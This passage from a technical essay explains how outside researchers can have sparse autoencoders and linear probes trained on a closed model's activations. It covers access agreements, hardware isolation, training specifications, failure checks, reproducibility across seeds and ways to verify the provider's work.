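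That exclusion complicates the release of a dictionary, because anyone with the SAE file can count the numbers in one decoder vector to find the model's hidden width, which is part of the architecture. The provider and researcher would have to agree on an exception before training starts, or reviewers would have to block the file's release at the end. There is a good reason for the rule, though, since an assessor who works with several developers could unintentionally carry one company's design choices to another.

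Anthropic's rules on publication also vary by tier. Evaluators in the first tier do narrowly scoped work and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute publicly. METR, in the third, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. These rules deal with written findings. A dictionary is harder to redact than a report because one fact can be spread over a billion numbers.

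OpenAI's programme comes closer to the case of an outsider fitting dictionaries. Goodfire, one of its four assessors, will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's platform to analyse models during training runs. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, they will have access to internal signals from training. Goodfire has already run the activation pipeline on an open trillion-parameter model.

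But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The newsletter thezvi welcomed the extra help on interpretability but wrote that the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. IT之家 relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion earlier in 2026, and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. Goodfire's managers turned the sale down because they expected to do better by staying independent and selling to several developers. Selling to several developers gives Goodfire good reason to protect its clients' secrets, but also some reason not to publish a dictionary that embarrasses one of them.

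The other assessors' terms show what an academic researcher might be offered. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for a secure on-site environment, cool-off periods and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Six weeks would be more than enough to train a dictionary, which takes a few days of computing. OpenAI also pays for the computing that Transluce and Apollo Research, another of the four, need. This is convenient for a small organisation, but it means that OpenAI can end an inconvenient line of work by withholding GPUs.

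Apollo's terms would be harder for a dictionary project to work under. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. Each of those could apply to a request for activations. Critics quoted by Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected to the narrow scope and to assessors' lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, does not specify what that means in practice.

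A researcher who wants to keep a copy of a dictionary therefore cannot cite METR or Goodfire as a precedent, because these programmes promise the public only reports and findings. She would have to negotiate the release of the file, including its size and precision, who may hold it and whether she may publish it. She should do so before she signs anything, because she will have much less bargaining power once the dictionary is on the provider's disk.

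### Hardware isolation at a third party

Hardware isolation, often sold as confidential computing, aims to let two parties compute together without showing each other their data. The processor and GPU prevent anyone outside a protected area, including the machine's operator, from reading its contents. The chip can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation, and anyone can check that fingerprint against the chip maker's public records.

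To train a dictionary, the provider and the researcher would first agree on a program that loads the model, reads the text, trains the SAE, saves it and deletes everything else. Both read the source code and compute its fingerprint. A cloud company starts the program on isolated machines, and the chips report what they are running. If the fingerprint matches, the provider releases the key that decrypts its weights and the researcher releases the key to her text. The provider reviews the finished dictionary before it goes to the researcher.

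The researcher can keep her text secret from the provider and get evidence of which code ran, neither of which is possible with a specification. The secrecy matters when she is looking for a backdoor that the provider's own staff may have planted. If the fingerprint covers the weights, she can also check that a later run used the same model, but not that it is the model the public uses. The release review weakens the secrecy somewhat, because the provider sees the dictionary and can guess at the text from what its latents respond to.

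The provider takes on more risk because its weights, 1 TB at 8 bits, now sit on somebody else's machine, and their safety depends on the chip maker's design and keys. Researchers have bypassed such protections before, and an operator with physical access to the hardware is well placed to try. A provider that already rents servers from a cloud company may see this as a small step, but one that keeps its best model on its own premises is likely to refuse or to insist on running the isolated machines there, which brings back some of the researcher's doubts about who controls them.

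Isolation also slows the work down, by an amount that depends on how the job moves data. The chip computes on unencrypted data internally, so the slowdown comes mostly from encrypting and decrypting data that passes between chips. Copying out activations at Goodfire's 14,000 tokens a second produces 0.2 GB a second for the example model, which one or two ordinary processor cores can encrypt. The traffic between the eight GPUs is much heavier. If they merge partial results twice in each of 60 layers, they exchange 120 vectors for every token, or about 24 GB a second. An isolated system that encrypts those links at full speed should slow down only a little, but one that sends this traffic through the main processor could become several times slower. The two sides can measure the slowdown in a few GPU-hours by running the same batch of text with isolation on and off.

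For a first dictionary, the easiest arrangement to get approved is probably for the provider's staff to train it to the researcher's specification, since this needs no new service, outside code or office pass. However, the researcher receives the dictionary without having seen its training. Remote execution becomes worth building when several researchers each want many runs. Isolated hardware makes most sense when the researcher's text must stay hidden from the provider.

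## Training and accepting a dictionary without seeing its data

Someone who trains an SAE on an open model can look at the activations whenever the results seem odd, change the code and start again. A researcher who relies on a provider to train her dictionary has no such option. She has to settle most of her choices beforehand and judge the run from a short log. The procedure has six steps:

1. She rehearses the whole run on an open model of similar design, where she can inspect everything.
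2. She writes a specification that fixes the settings and the conditions for acceptance.
3. The provider runs a small pilot on the closed model.
4. The provider trains a sweep of small dictionaries to choose the settings that the rehearsal could not.
5. The provider does the full run, with more than one random seed if possible.
6. She tests the result while it is still inside the boundary, and accepts or rejects it before the file uses up the export budget.

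### Four numbers to ask for

The SAELens software library logs each run's sparsity, squared error, share of dead features and explained variance, according to its guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*. An outside researcher needs mostly the same numbers, plus a measure of how well the language model still works with the dictionary in place.

The reconstruction error should come as a share of the variance:

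unexplained share = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − m‖²

Here m is the average activation, and both sums run over the same tokens. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average.

The number of active latents per token is the average count of non-zero entries in z. The dead share is the fraction of latents that have not fired within a window of recent tokens. The specification has to fix the length of that window. Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used 20 batches of 8,192, or about 164,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would usually count as dead under the shorter window and alive under the longer one.

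To find the rise in prediction loss, the provider runs the model on held-out text, replaces the activations at the chosen layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. The researcher should ask for this rise rather than the "loss recovered" that many papers report, which compares the dictionary with setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing damages a model so badly that nearly any dictionary looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but with its reconstructions substituted in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

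With batches of 4,096 tokens, a run on 3 billion tokens has about 732,000 steps. Logging the first three numbers at every step takes 9 MB, under 1% of a one-gigabyte budget. The prediction loss requires extra passes through the model, but computing it once every thousand steps is enough.

Acceptable values depend heavily on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and 32 active, left 13.8% of the variance unexplained. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula, with n latents of which k are active:

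unexplained share = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 65,536 latents and k = 32, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.20, so the SAE leaves about 45% unexplained. The second term does not depend on n, so adding latents cannot bring GPT-4's unexplained share below 20% at this sparsity. A researcher who copied a 15% limit from GPT-2 would reject every dictionary an honest provider could train. The formula fits one family of models at one depth, and the example model may behave differently. She should therefore take her limits from the rehearsal and the pilot.

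### Rehearsing on an open model

Kimi K2 is the obvious model to rehearse on because the example model is the same size. At the speed Goodfire reported, generating activations for 100 million tokens takes two hours on one eight-GPU node and costs about 50 dollars. She can therefore do many short rehearsals and one at full length, which costs under 2,000 dollars. For debugging, a model that fits on one GPU is even cheaper.

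The rehearsal produces working code and a first idea of what the four numbers look like when nothing is wrong. She should also break the run on purpose, for example by switching off the shuffling, removing the protection against dead latents, or training on the wrong text, and keep the log each time. She can then compare logs from the closed model with these examples of faulty runs.

She should also train twice with the same seed and data order and record how closely the two dictionaries agree. They will probably not be identical, because GPUs working in parallel add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. She will need this baseline if the provider later runs her code on the open model.

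The results of a rehearsal may still not hold for the closed model, since two models of the same size can differ in how large their activations get and how many features they have at a given depth. The pilot is meant to find such differences.

### Writing the specification

A specification for the example model might read as follows:

| Setting | Value | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | Gao and colleagues' choice for GPT-4 |
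| Text | 3 billion tokens, partly public web text and partly text of the kind she will study | Her research question |
| Passage length | 1,024 tokens | Length of the texts she will study |
| Batches | 4,096 activations, drawn at random from a buffer of a million | Rehearsal |
| Normalisation | A rule; the provider measures the constants | Rehearsal, corrected by the pilot |
| Latents | 65,536 | Export budget |
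| Sparsity rule | BatchTopK, 32 active on average | Rehearsal, corrected by the sweep |
| Learning rate | A formula applied to the sweep's result | Sweep |
| Number format | 32 bits in training, 8 bits for export | Rehearsal |
| Seeds | Two numbers, named in advance | Arbitrary |

She gives the layer as a fraction of the model's depth because the provider may not want to reveal how many layers there are. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer near the end, where the model should hold many features but has not yet specialised in predicting the next token. For GPT-2 small they used the layer three quarters of the way through, and their early SAEs on its last layer looked worse.

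Gao and colleagues cut all their text into 64-token pieces and found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream holds more features by then. Someone who wants to study long conversations should therefore train on long passages and ask for the reconstruction error by token position.

Normalisation brings the activations to a standard scale so that one learning rate works. Gao and colleagues subtracted each vector's mean and scaled the vector to length 1. Other recipes scale the whole dataset by a single factor. The researcher can specify either rule without knowing any of the values. If the rule involves constants, the provider can incorporate them into the finished dictionary's weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, so that the dictionary works on raw activations.

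Advice on the sparsity rule has changed since 2024. Decode Research now describes TopK as legacy and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so a complicated token can have 50 and a simple one 10. After training, the software replaces the batch rule with a threshold so that the dictionary can process one token at a time. He et al. made a similar conversion for their TopK dictionaries. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Decode Research thinks it may be better but is trickier to train. The original form has several settings to tune and works best with at least 2 billion tokens. BatchTopK is safer when each failed attempt means waiting a week for an engineer, because it produces the specified average number of active latents.

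The activations can stay at 16 bits, but the dictionary should train at 32 bits. Decode Research finds that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often struggle to train in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format.

### The pilot, the sweep and the full run

For the pilot, the provider trains a dictionary of 8,192 latents on 100 million tokens of the closed model's activations. Besides the four numbers, the researcher asks for a few facts about the activations that she would otherwise have looked up herself:

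- the average length of the vectors, separately for the first token of each passage and for all the others
- the size of the largest entry relative to a typical one
- the share of the variance that lies along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction in which the activations vary most

These come to a few dozen bytes. They reveal whether the closed model needs a different normalisation from the open one.

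The sweep then covers five learning rates, each twice the one before, and two sparsity levels (32 and 64 active latents). The resulting ten small dictionaries can all train on the same stream of activations. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate that still converges falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of latents. If the best rate at 8,192 latents is 0.0004, then at 65,536 latents it should be about 0.0004 / √8, or 0.00014. They also found that the best rate for a fixed amount of compute is about four times the best rate for training until the error stops falling. A sweep that stops early will therefore pick too high a rate for a long run. The full run can correct for this by lowering the rate over the last fifth of training, a common schedule.

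Nobody will monitor the full run for the researcher, so the code has to handle known failures. Gao and colleagues had to cap the size of the gradient to keep their GPT-4 SAEs stable at higher learning rates. Part of their loss also occasionally became NaN at large scale, and they set it to zero in those cases to protect the run. The specification should also say when to stop, for instance if more than a third of the latents are dead after 500 million tokens. That saves the provider most of the compute a bad run would use.

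A flat error curve is a poor reason to stop training early. Gao and colleagues tested whether their SAEs had found meaningful concepts by measuring how well the best single latent did on each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. On GPT-4, these scores kept improving throughout training, though in the 16-million-latent SAE they began to improve only after about 10 billion tokens.

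### Four failures and how they appear in the log

#### Dead latents

A latent that stops entering the top k receives no gradient, so it may never fire again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent this. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE by starting each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. The auxiliary loss increases compute by about 10%. He and colleagues rarely had trouble with dead latents even without it, so the problem depends on the training recipe.

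The dead share in the log measures this failure directly. It spikes early and then falls even in a healthy run, but a share that is still rising halfway through is a cause for concern. Dead latents also raise the unexplained share, because they make the dictionary effectively smaller. By Gao and colleagues' formula, a GPT-4 SAE that lost 90% of its 65,536 latents would leave 56% of the variance unexplained instead of 45%.

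#### A few very large entries

Some models produce "massive activations", in which a handful of entries are far larger than the rest, often at the first token of a passage. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's activation vector is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. At ten times the length, its squared length is a hundred times as large, so it accounts for about 61% of the total in a 64-token passage. Without normalisation, training therefore goes mostly towards reconstructing one uninformative token.

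This failure is dangerous because the training log looks excellent. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found models in which up to 99.9% of the variance lies along PC1. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. Both figures can hold if about 0.12% of the total variance lies outside PC1, since a third of that is 0.04%, and that 0.12% may contain everything the researcher cares about.

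The warning sign is an unexplained share near zero with a much larger rise in prediction loss than such a good reconstruction should cause. If the pilot shows that most of the variance lies along PC1, she should ask for the unexplained share with PC1 taken out. Delisle and Tan remove PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on what remains and add PC1 back to the reconstruction. At the same sparsity, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%. The provider has to approve the PC1 direction for export along with the dictionary, and for the example model it takes 14 KB.

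#### Poor shuffling

If the provider's code skips the shuffling, it might fill each batch of 4,096 activations with four whole passages of 1,024 tokens. A chess latent that fires on 100 tokens in one passage out of a thousand would then go about 250 steps without firing and get a large update from all 100 tokens at once. With a shuffled buffer of a million activations, it would fire on about one token every two or three steps. Gerasimov and colleagues drew batches of 8,192 from a buffer of only 262,144 activations, so a million is on the generous side.

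Without shuffling, the unexplained share will probably jump from step to step, because each batch reflects the difficulty of a few passages. If the code does shuffle but the buffer is too small, the jumps should recur each time the buffer refills. The share of dead latents may also be higher, since rare latents go longer without a signal. A learning rate that is too high also makes the error jump. To tell these causes apart, the researcher can ask for the number of different passages in each batch, which should be close to a thousand with shuffling and four without.

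#### The wrong text

A dictionary trained on web pages can do well on held-out web pages and still do badly on the customer conversations that the researcher wants to study. To check for this, the researcher can have the provider compute the four numbers separately on a sample of the target text. If the dictionary fits that text poorly, the unexplained share and the prediction loss will be worse than on the training corpus. With BatchTopK, the number of active latents per token can also drift away from the specified 32 on unfamiliar text, because the finished dictionary uses a fixed threshold. A plain TopK dictionary doesn't show this sign because it always has exactly k active latents.

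Cho and colleagues, as cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argue that text the model didn't write can fall partly outside what it normally handles. They got more consistent dictionaries by training on text the model had written. For a chat model, the provider could mix in the model's own answers to public prompts, though generating them is slower than running the model on existing text.

### How much the seed matters

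A dictionary can pass all these checks, yet retraining it with a different seed can produce different latents. The seed sets the random initial values of the encoder and decoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder vectors and its two decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, a model 50 times larger, shared 30%.

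More training increased the overlap between seeds, while more latents or more active latents reduced it. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average Pythia SAE appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Many of these latents had clear explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 when tested on new text.

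Other researchers have found much better agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to two seeds at three layers of a small model. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high overlap used smaller dictionaries and ReLU, which they also found to be more stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this more finely. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent reappeared in the others, using decoder vectors only. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. The choice of sparsity rule changed it considerably:

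| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

BatchTopK is more convenient, but on this evidence, a researcher who can tune JumpReLU in rehearsal gets a more reproducible dictionary with almost the same reconstruction quality.

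The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. They fired less often, mostly on surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, they covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as each run dividing the same region into different pieces, though they do not claim that this explains every unstable latent.

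Massive activations make the latents that researchers look at first harder to reproduce. Delisle and Tan found that in affected models, an average of 3 of the 50 most important latents had a match in a second run, compared with about 23 of a random 50. After they removed PC1, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 had a match.

SAEs with similar dictionaries can also activate different latents on the same token. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that pairs of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between paired decoder vectors. But the sets of latents active on the same token overlapped by only 40%, measured as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Each SAE had 40 active latents, so about 23 were shared. Someone who reads a single token's active latents as a list of the concepts the model is representing would get a noticeably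 different list from an SAE trained with another seed.

The largest effect is on intervention. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied a model that estimates the properties of galaxies. Its brightness estimates collapsed when it was given a misplaced map of detected objects. Kendiukhov trained 15 dictionaries and used latents from each to build a direction that, added to the model's activations, should undo the damage. These directions recovered between 26% and 75% of it. Three dictionaries with identical settings and different seeds recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%, a spread of 18.4 points. A direction made by subtracting one average activation from another recovered 64.3%, more than 13 of the 15 dictionaries. The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error recovered only 53.5%, so the usual quality measure did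 not identify the one that worked best. The model has 314 million parameters and is not a language model, and the dictionaries trained on only 576,000 activations, so the 18-point spread may not carry over to a trillion-parameter chat model. But there is no particular reason to expect a large model to be free of this variation between seeds, and a test with one seed would not reveal it.

Averages can hide all of this. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on synthetic data with known features. The average recovery score barely changed across three seeds, but 55% of the features were recovered with some seeds and not others. This result is weak evidence about language models, and AI agents drafted most of the preprint, but it fits the other results.

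#### When the provider allows only one run

With only one dictionary, the researcher can make claims about latents she has checked on fresh text. She should not claim that the model lacks a feature because the dictionary has no latent for it, since a dictionary trained with another seed might have one. This seriously limits a backdoor search. Before making a causal claim based on a single latent, she should also compare it with a simpler method, such as the difference between two averages.

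"One run" often means one export, however, so several seeds can train on the same stream of activations. Each extra seed adds only about $450 of computing. The provider can compare the dictionaries inside the boundary and export one of them with a score for each latent. The score is the latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the other dictionaries. The scores for 65,536 latents take up 131 KB at 16 bits each. Chance matches are not a concern, because two random directions in 7,168 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01.

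With more seeds, the provider can build the dictionary from the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained briefly starting from those. The result explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. A modest number of source SAEs was enough. The method has only been shown to work on small models, so she should include it in the rehearsal before asking the provider to use it.

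### Accepting the result when only the provider has the data

The log comes from the provider, and so does every number in it. To guard against both honest mistakes and deliberate changes, the researcher can combine several checks, each of which covers different errors:

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and limits fixed in advance | Changed settings; picking the most flattering of many runs, if the provider must report them all | A false log |
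| Test texts chosen after training | Poor fit to the text she will study; tuning to a known test; a dictionary from a different layer than the tests use | The same wrong model or layer in both training and testing |
| Second seed | An unlucky run; corrupted or meaningless activations | Any mistake both runs share, such as the wrong corpus |
| Same code on an open model | Bugs in the provider's pipeline, including shuffling and number format | Anything the provider does only in the closed run |
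| Planted text | A missing or replaced corpus | Removal of other documents |
| Proof of training | Any departure from the agreed code, text and weights | A run on weights that differ from the public model's |

#### Fixing things in advance

Before the pilot, the researcher and the provider agree on the specification, the code, the limits for the four numbers, and a rule for updating those limits after the pilot. For example, the unexplained share may be at most a tenth higher than the pilot and the sweep predict, and the dead share at most 10%. Each side keeps a cryptographic hash of the agreed files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Agreeing on the terms in advance also protects the provider, because the researcher cannot reject a dictionary for reasons she thought of after seeing it.

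#### Test texts chosen after training

When training ends, the provider sends her the hash of the finished dictionary. She sends the test texts only after she has the hash. The dictionary file she later receives has to match it, so the provider can no longer adjust the dictionary to suit the texts. A thousand passages of 1,024 tokens, about 4 MB of text, would be enough. She can include yes-or-no tasks like those Gao and colleagues used and ask for the best single latent's score on each.

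She will also want to know which latents fire on which tokens. With 32 active latents per token, the indices and values take 128 bytes per token, or 131 MB for all the test texts. But she could use the decoder to turn those values back into approximate activations, so the provider should treat this output like a small export of activations. Sending only the indices reveals less and is enough to check what each latent responds to.

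To check that the tests use the right model, the researcher can ask the provider for the model's prediction loss on the test texts without the dictionary. If the public version of the model returns token probabilities, she can compute the same loss herself. A mismatch suggests a different version of the model or an unknown system prompt. If the provider restricts access to these probabilities, as many do, she has to trust that the version is correct.

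#### A second seed

Readable latents are poor evidence that the training went well. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automated explanations of the latents could still score highly, but the share of latents that reappeared across seeds fell sharply. Training with a second seed can therefore expose a pipeline that feeds the dictionary meaningless numbers, even when the latents look sensible. This check works only if the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, which probably made another group's comparison of those dictionaries look better than it should have.

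#### The same code on an open model

The provider runs the agreed code on Kimi K2 inside its own systems and gives the researcher the resulting dictionary without restrictions, since the model is public. The researcher runs the same code on her own machines with the same seed and data order. If the two dictionaries agree about as closely as her two same-seed runs did in the rehearsal, the provider's pipeline works. If they agree only as closely as runs with different seeds, the pipelines differ somewhere, and she can look for the cause because she can see all the activations. This is probably the most useful check against honest mistakes, but it does little to catch deliberate errors because the provider knows which run is the test.

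#### Planted text

If the researcher supplies the corpus, she can test whether the dictionary was trained on it by planting text, such as invented documents that repeat a few nonsense phrases about 100,000 times. After training, she sends new text containing those phrases and similar phrases that were not in the corpus. A dictionary trained on her corpus should reconstruct the activations for the planted phrases more accurately than those for the similar ones. Whether the difference is large enough to measure depends on the model and the number of repetitions, so she should try the test in the rehearsal. The invented documents should look ordinary, or a routine filter for junk text may remove them.

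#### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof of training could replace most of these checks. The provider would publish hashes of its weights, the text and the code, train the dictionary, and produce a proof that this code, applied to these weights and this text, gives exactly this dictionary. The researcher could verify the proof on a laptop without seeing any inputs except her own. She could then detect dropped documents, altered settings and latents removed afterwards.

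The obstacle is the cost of producing such a proof, which takes far more computation than the work it covers, often by a factor of thousands or more. Demonstrations so far have used much smaller networks. Generating the activations and training the dictionary take about 630 GPU-hours, so even at a factor of 1,000, the proof would take 630,000 GPU-hours and cost about 1.9 million dollars. Proof systems also need exact arithmetic, whereas GPUs round, so the provider would have to run a modified version of the model. The proof would apply only to the weights behind the published hash, and the researcher would need another proof to know that the public service uses those weights.

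A cheaper option is to spot-check the run. The provider saves the dictionary and the optimiser's state every 1,000 steps, which takes about 8 TB of storage inside the boundary. It sends the researcher only the hashes, so almost nothing is exported. After training, she picks 60 of the 732 segments at random to be repeated from the saved states, which would take about 50 GPU-hours. If the provider had tampered with 5% of the segments, she would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. Rounding will prevent exact matches, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and small changes within it could go undetected. To detect deception as well as mistakes, the segments must be repeated by someone independent of the provider or on isolated hardware that reports which code it loaded.

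## Training probes inside the boundary

A researcher who already knows what she wants to detect can request a probe, which is much smaller than a dictionary. She sends labeled texts, the provider runs the model over them once and fits the probe, and she gets back one vector of 7,168 numbers and an offset. Suppose she wants to detect requests for help with a cyberattack and sends 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each, or 20 MB in total. At the speed Goodfire reported, one eight-GPU node can process them in six minutes for about $2.40. If the provider averages the activations over each text, it has 143 MB of vectors, and one ordinary machine can fit the probe to them in minutes.

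Checking the result is also simpler. She holds back 1,000 labeled texts. Once the provider has committed to a vector, she sends the texts without their labels and calculates the error rate from the returned scores. A dishonest provider could have another model label the texts and invent scores to match, but an honest mistake would show up immediately in the error rate.

Existing tools for remote probing fit the probe outside the boundary. The open-source library lmprobe fits probes to models on NDIF, the remote execution service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built. According to lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the server sends the activations back to the researcher's computer, which stores them and fits the probe. This is harmless with an open model, but with a closed one the fitting code has to run on the server so that only the fitted probe vector leaves.

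### Three ways to find the vector

The simplest method is the difference of means from the first section. If m₁ is the mean activation of the "yes" texts and m₀ that of the "no" texts, then

w = m₁ − m₀

b = −w · (m₁ + m₀)/2

The offset b puts the dividing line halfway between the two means. This ignores how the activations spread around their means, which the linear discriminant, a method from the 1930s, takes into account:

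w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

S is the within-class covariance matrix. It gives how much each entry of the activation varies and how much each pair of entries varies together.

Take activations with only two entries. Attack requests average (3, 1) and ordinary requests (1, 1), so the mean difference is (2, 0). The first entry also rises when a text is technical, whether or not it is harmful, and the second entry mostly tracks how technical the text is. Let S have the rows (5, 2) and (2, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, −2) and (−2, 5), so the discriminant gives w = (2, −4). The negative weight subtracts the part of the first entry that comes from technical language. A harmless but very technical text might have the activation (4, 2.5):

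| Method | w | b | Score of the harmless text | Accuracy on both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 0) | −4 | 4, a false alarm | 67% |
| Linear discriminant | (2, −4) | 0 | −2, correct | 84% |

The accuracies assume equal numbers of each kind of text and a bell-curve spread.

Logistic regression, the optimisation described in the first section, adjusts w and b step by step. On data like the toy example, it would reach the same answer as the discriminant. It works better than the discriminant when the spread is irregular, because the texts near the dividing line influence the result most.

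### Which summary statistics are enough

Logistic regression needs every activation on every training pass, because how much each text changes the probe depends on the probe's current score for that text. The provider therefore has to run it inside the boundary. The other two methods need only averages, so if the provider exports the class means and one covariance matrix, the researcher can fit those probes outside the boundary.

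The matrix is symmetric, so about 25.7 million of its 7,168 × 7,168 entries are distinct, and at 32 bits each they take 103 MB. That is not much less than the 143 MB of activations from her 10,000 texts, but the matrix stays the same size however many texts go into it.

One matrix also serves every way of labelling the same texts. The researcher can use the covariance of all the texts together, T, in place of S. If δ is the mean difference, n₁ and n₀ are the class sizes and N is their sum, then

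T = S + (n₁n₀/N²) δδᵀ

The extra term adds spread only along δ, so it changes the discriminant's length but not its direction. In the toy example, T has rows (6, 2) and (2, 1), and T⁻¹δ is (1, −2), which is half of (2, −4).

For each new property, the researcher still needs the mean of the new "yes" class. To avoid a separate export each time, the provider can sort the texts into, say, 200 kinds of request and export all 200 means, which take 2.9 MB. She can then combine kinds by averaging their means, weighted by the number of texts in each, and fit a probe to separate any group of kinds from any other. If a later property splits any of these kinds, she needs another export.

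With fewer than 7,168 texts the matrix has no inverse, and with only slightly more the inverse amplifies noise. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal. The provider can also estimate the matrix from a million activations on public text, which takes the node just over a minute, and use the labelled texts only to compute the means. The public activations should resemble those the probe will be used on, so if the probe is used on activations averaged over each text, the matrix should be estimated from averages too.

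The covariance matrix S reveals far more than a probe, which shows only the direction its labels pick out. S shows every direction in which the layer's activations vary, and how much, including whether a few massive entries dominate the layer and how many dimensions the model effectively uses there. It can probably also serve as a fingerprint. A fine-tuned model tends to keep most of the geometry of its base model, while a separately trained one has its own, so comparing matrices could reveal that a provider had built on a particular open-weight model. Anyone who also has the discriminant's weights w can multiply them by S to recover the raw mean difference.

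The means and covariance are not enough to train a dictionary. Someone could use them to generate any number of artificial activations, but these would lack the sparse structure that an SAE needs, because covariance records only how pairs of entries vary together.

### Classes that are too small

If a class contains only one text, its mean is that text's activation. Subtracting the mean of the "no" class hardly hides that activation, since the researcher may have the "no" mean or a good estimate of it. Logistic regression has the same weakness. With the usual penalty on large weights, its weight vector w is a weighted sum of the training activations. If there is only one "yes" text, w is proportional to that text's activation minus a weighted average of the others.

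A class with two examples is no safer than a class with one if the provider exports the class's own covariance matrix along with its mean. The matrix determines the difference between the two activations up to sign, so adding half of that difference to the mean and subtracting half from it gives both activations.

Statistical offices face this problem whenever they publish tables about people or companies. They commonly withhold any cell with fewer than a minimum number of contributors, often between 3 and 10, and many also withhold cells that one contributor dominates. Both rules carry over to probes. For example, one activation in a class of 20 may be ten times as long as the rest, as happens with massive activations. If the other 19 point in unrelated directions, the class mean lies within about 24 degrees of the long one. The provider can prevent this by scaling the activations to equal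 length before averaging them.

The count also has to be of different texts. A researcher who sends 100 copies of one document with trivial changes has a class of one. She can get round a naive rule by subtraction, too. If she receives the mean of 100 texts and later the mean of the same 100 plus one more, then

x = 101 × (second mean) − 100 × (first mean)

is the activation of the extra text. Rounding to 16 bits blurs it by only a few per cent. The minimum therefore has to apply to the difference between any two classes as well as to each class. Similarly, the provider should compute a covariance matrix once and refuse to reissue it with a slightly different set of texts.

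A minimum class size of 10 stops anyone from reading a single activation from a mean, but the mean still contains information about each text. If a class holds 100 unrelated activations, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the centred class mean, well above the chance level of about 0.01. Someone who could compute the activation of a suspected text could therefore tell whether it had been in the class. An outsider can't compute activations on the closed model, and the researcher already knows which texts she sent, so this test matters when the texts come from the provider's customers. For those texts, a minimum in the thousands would be more sensible.

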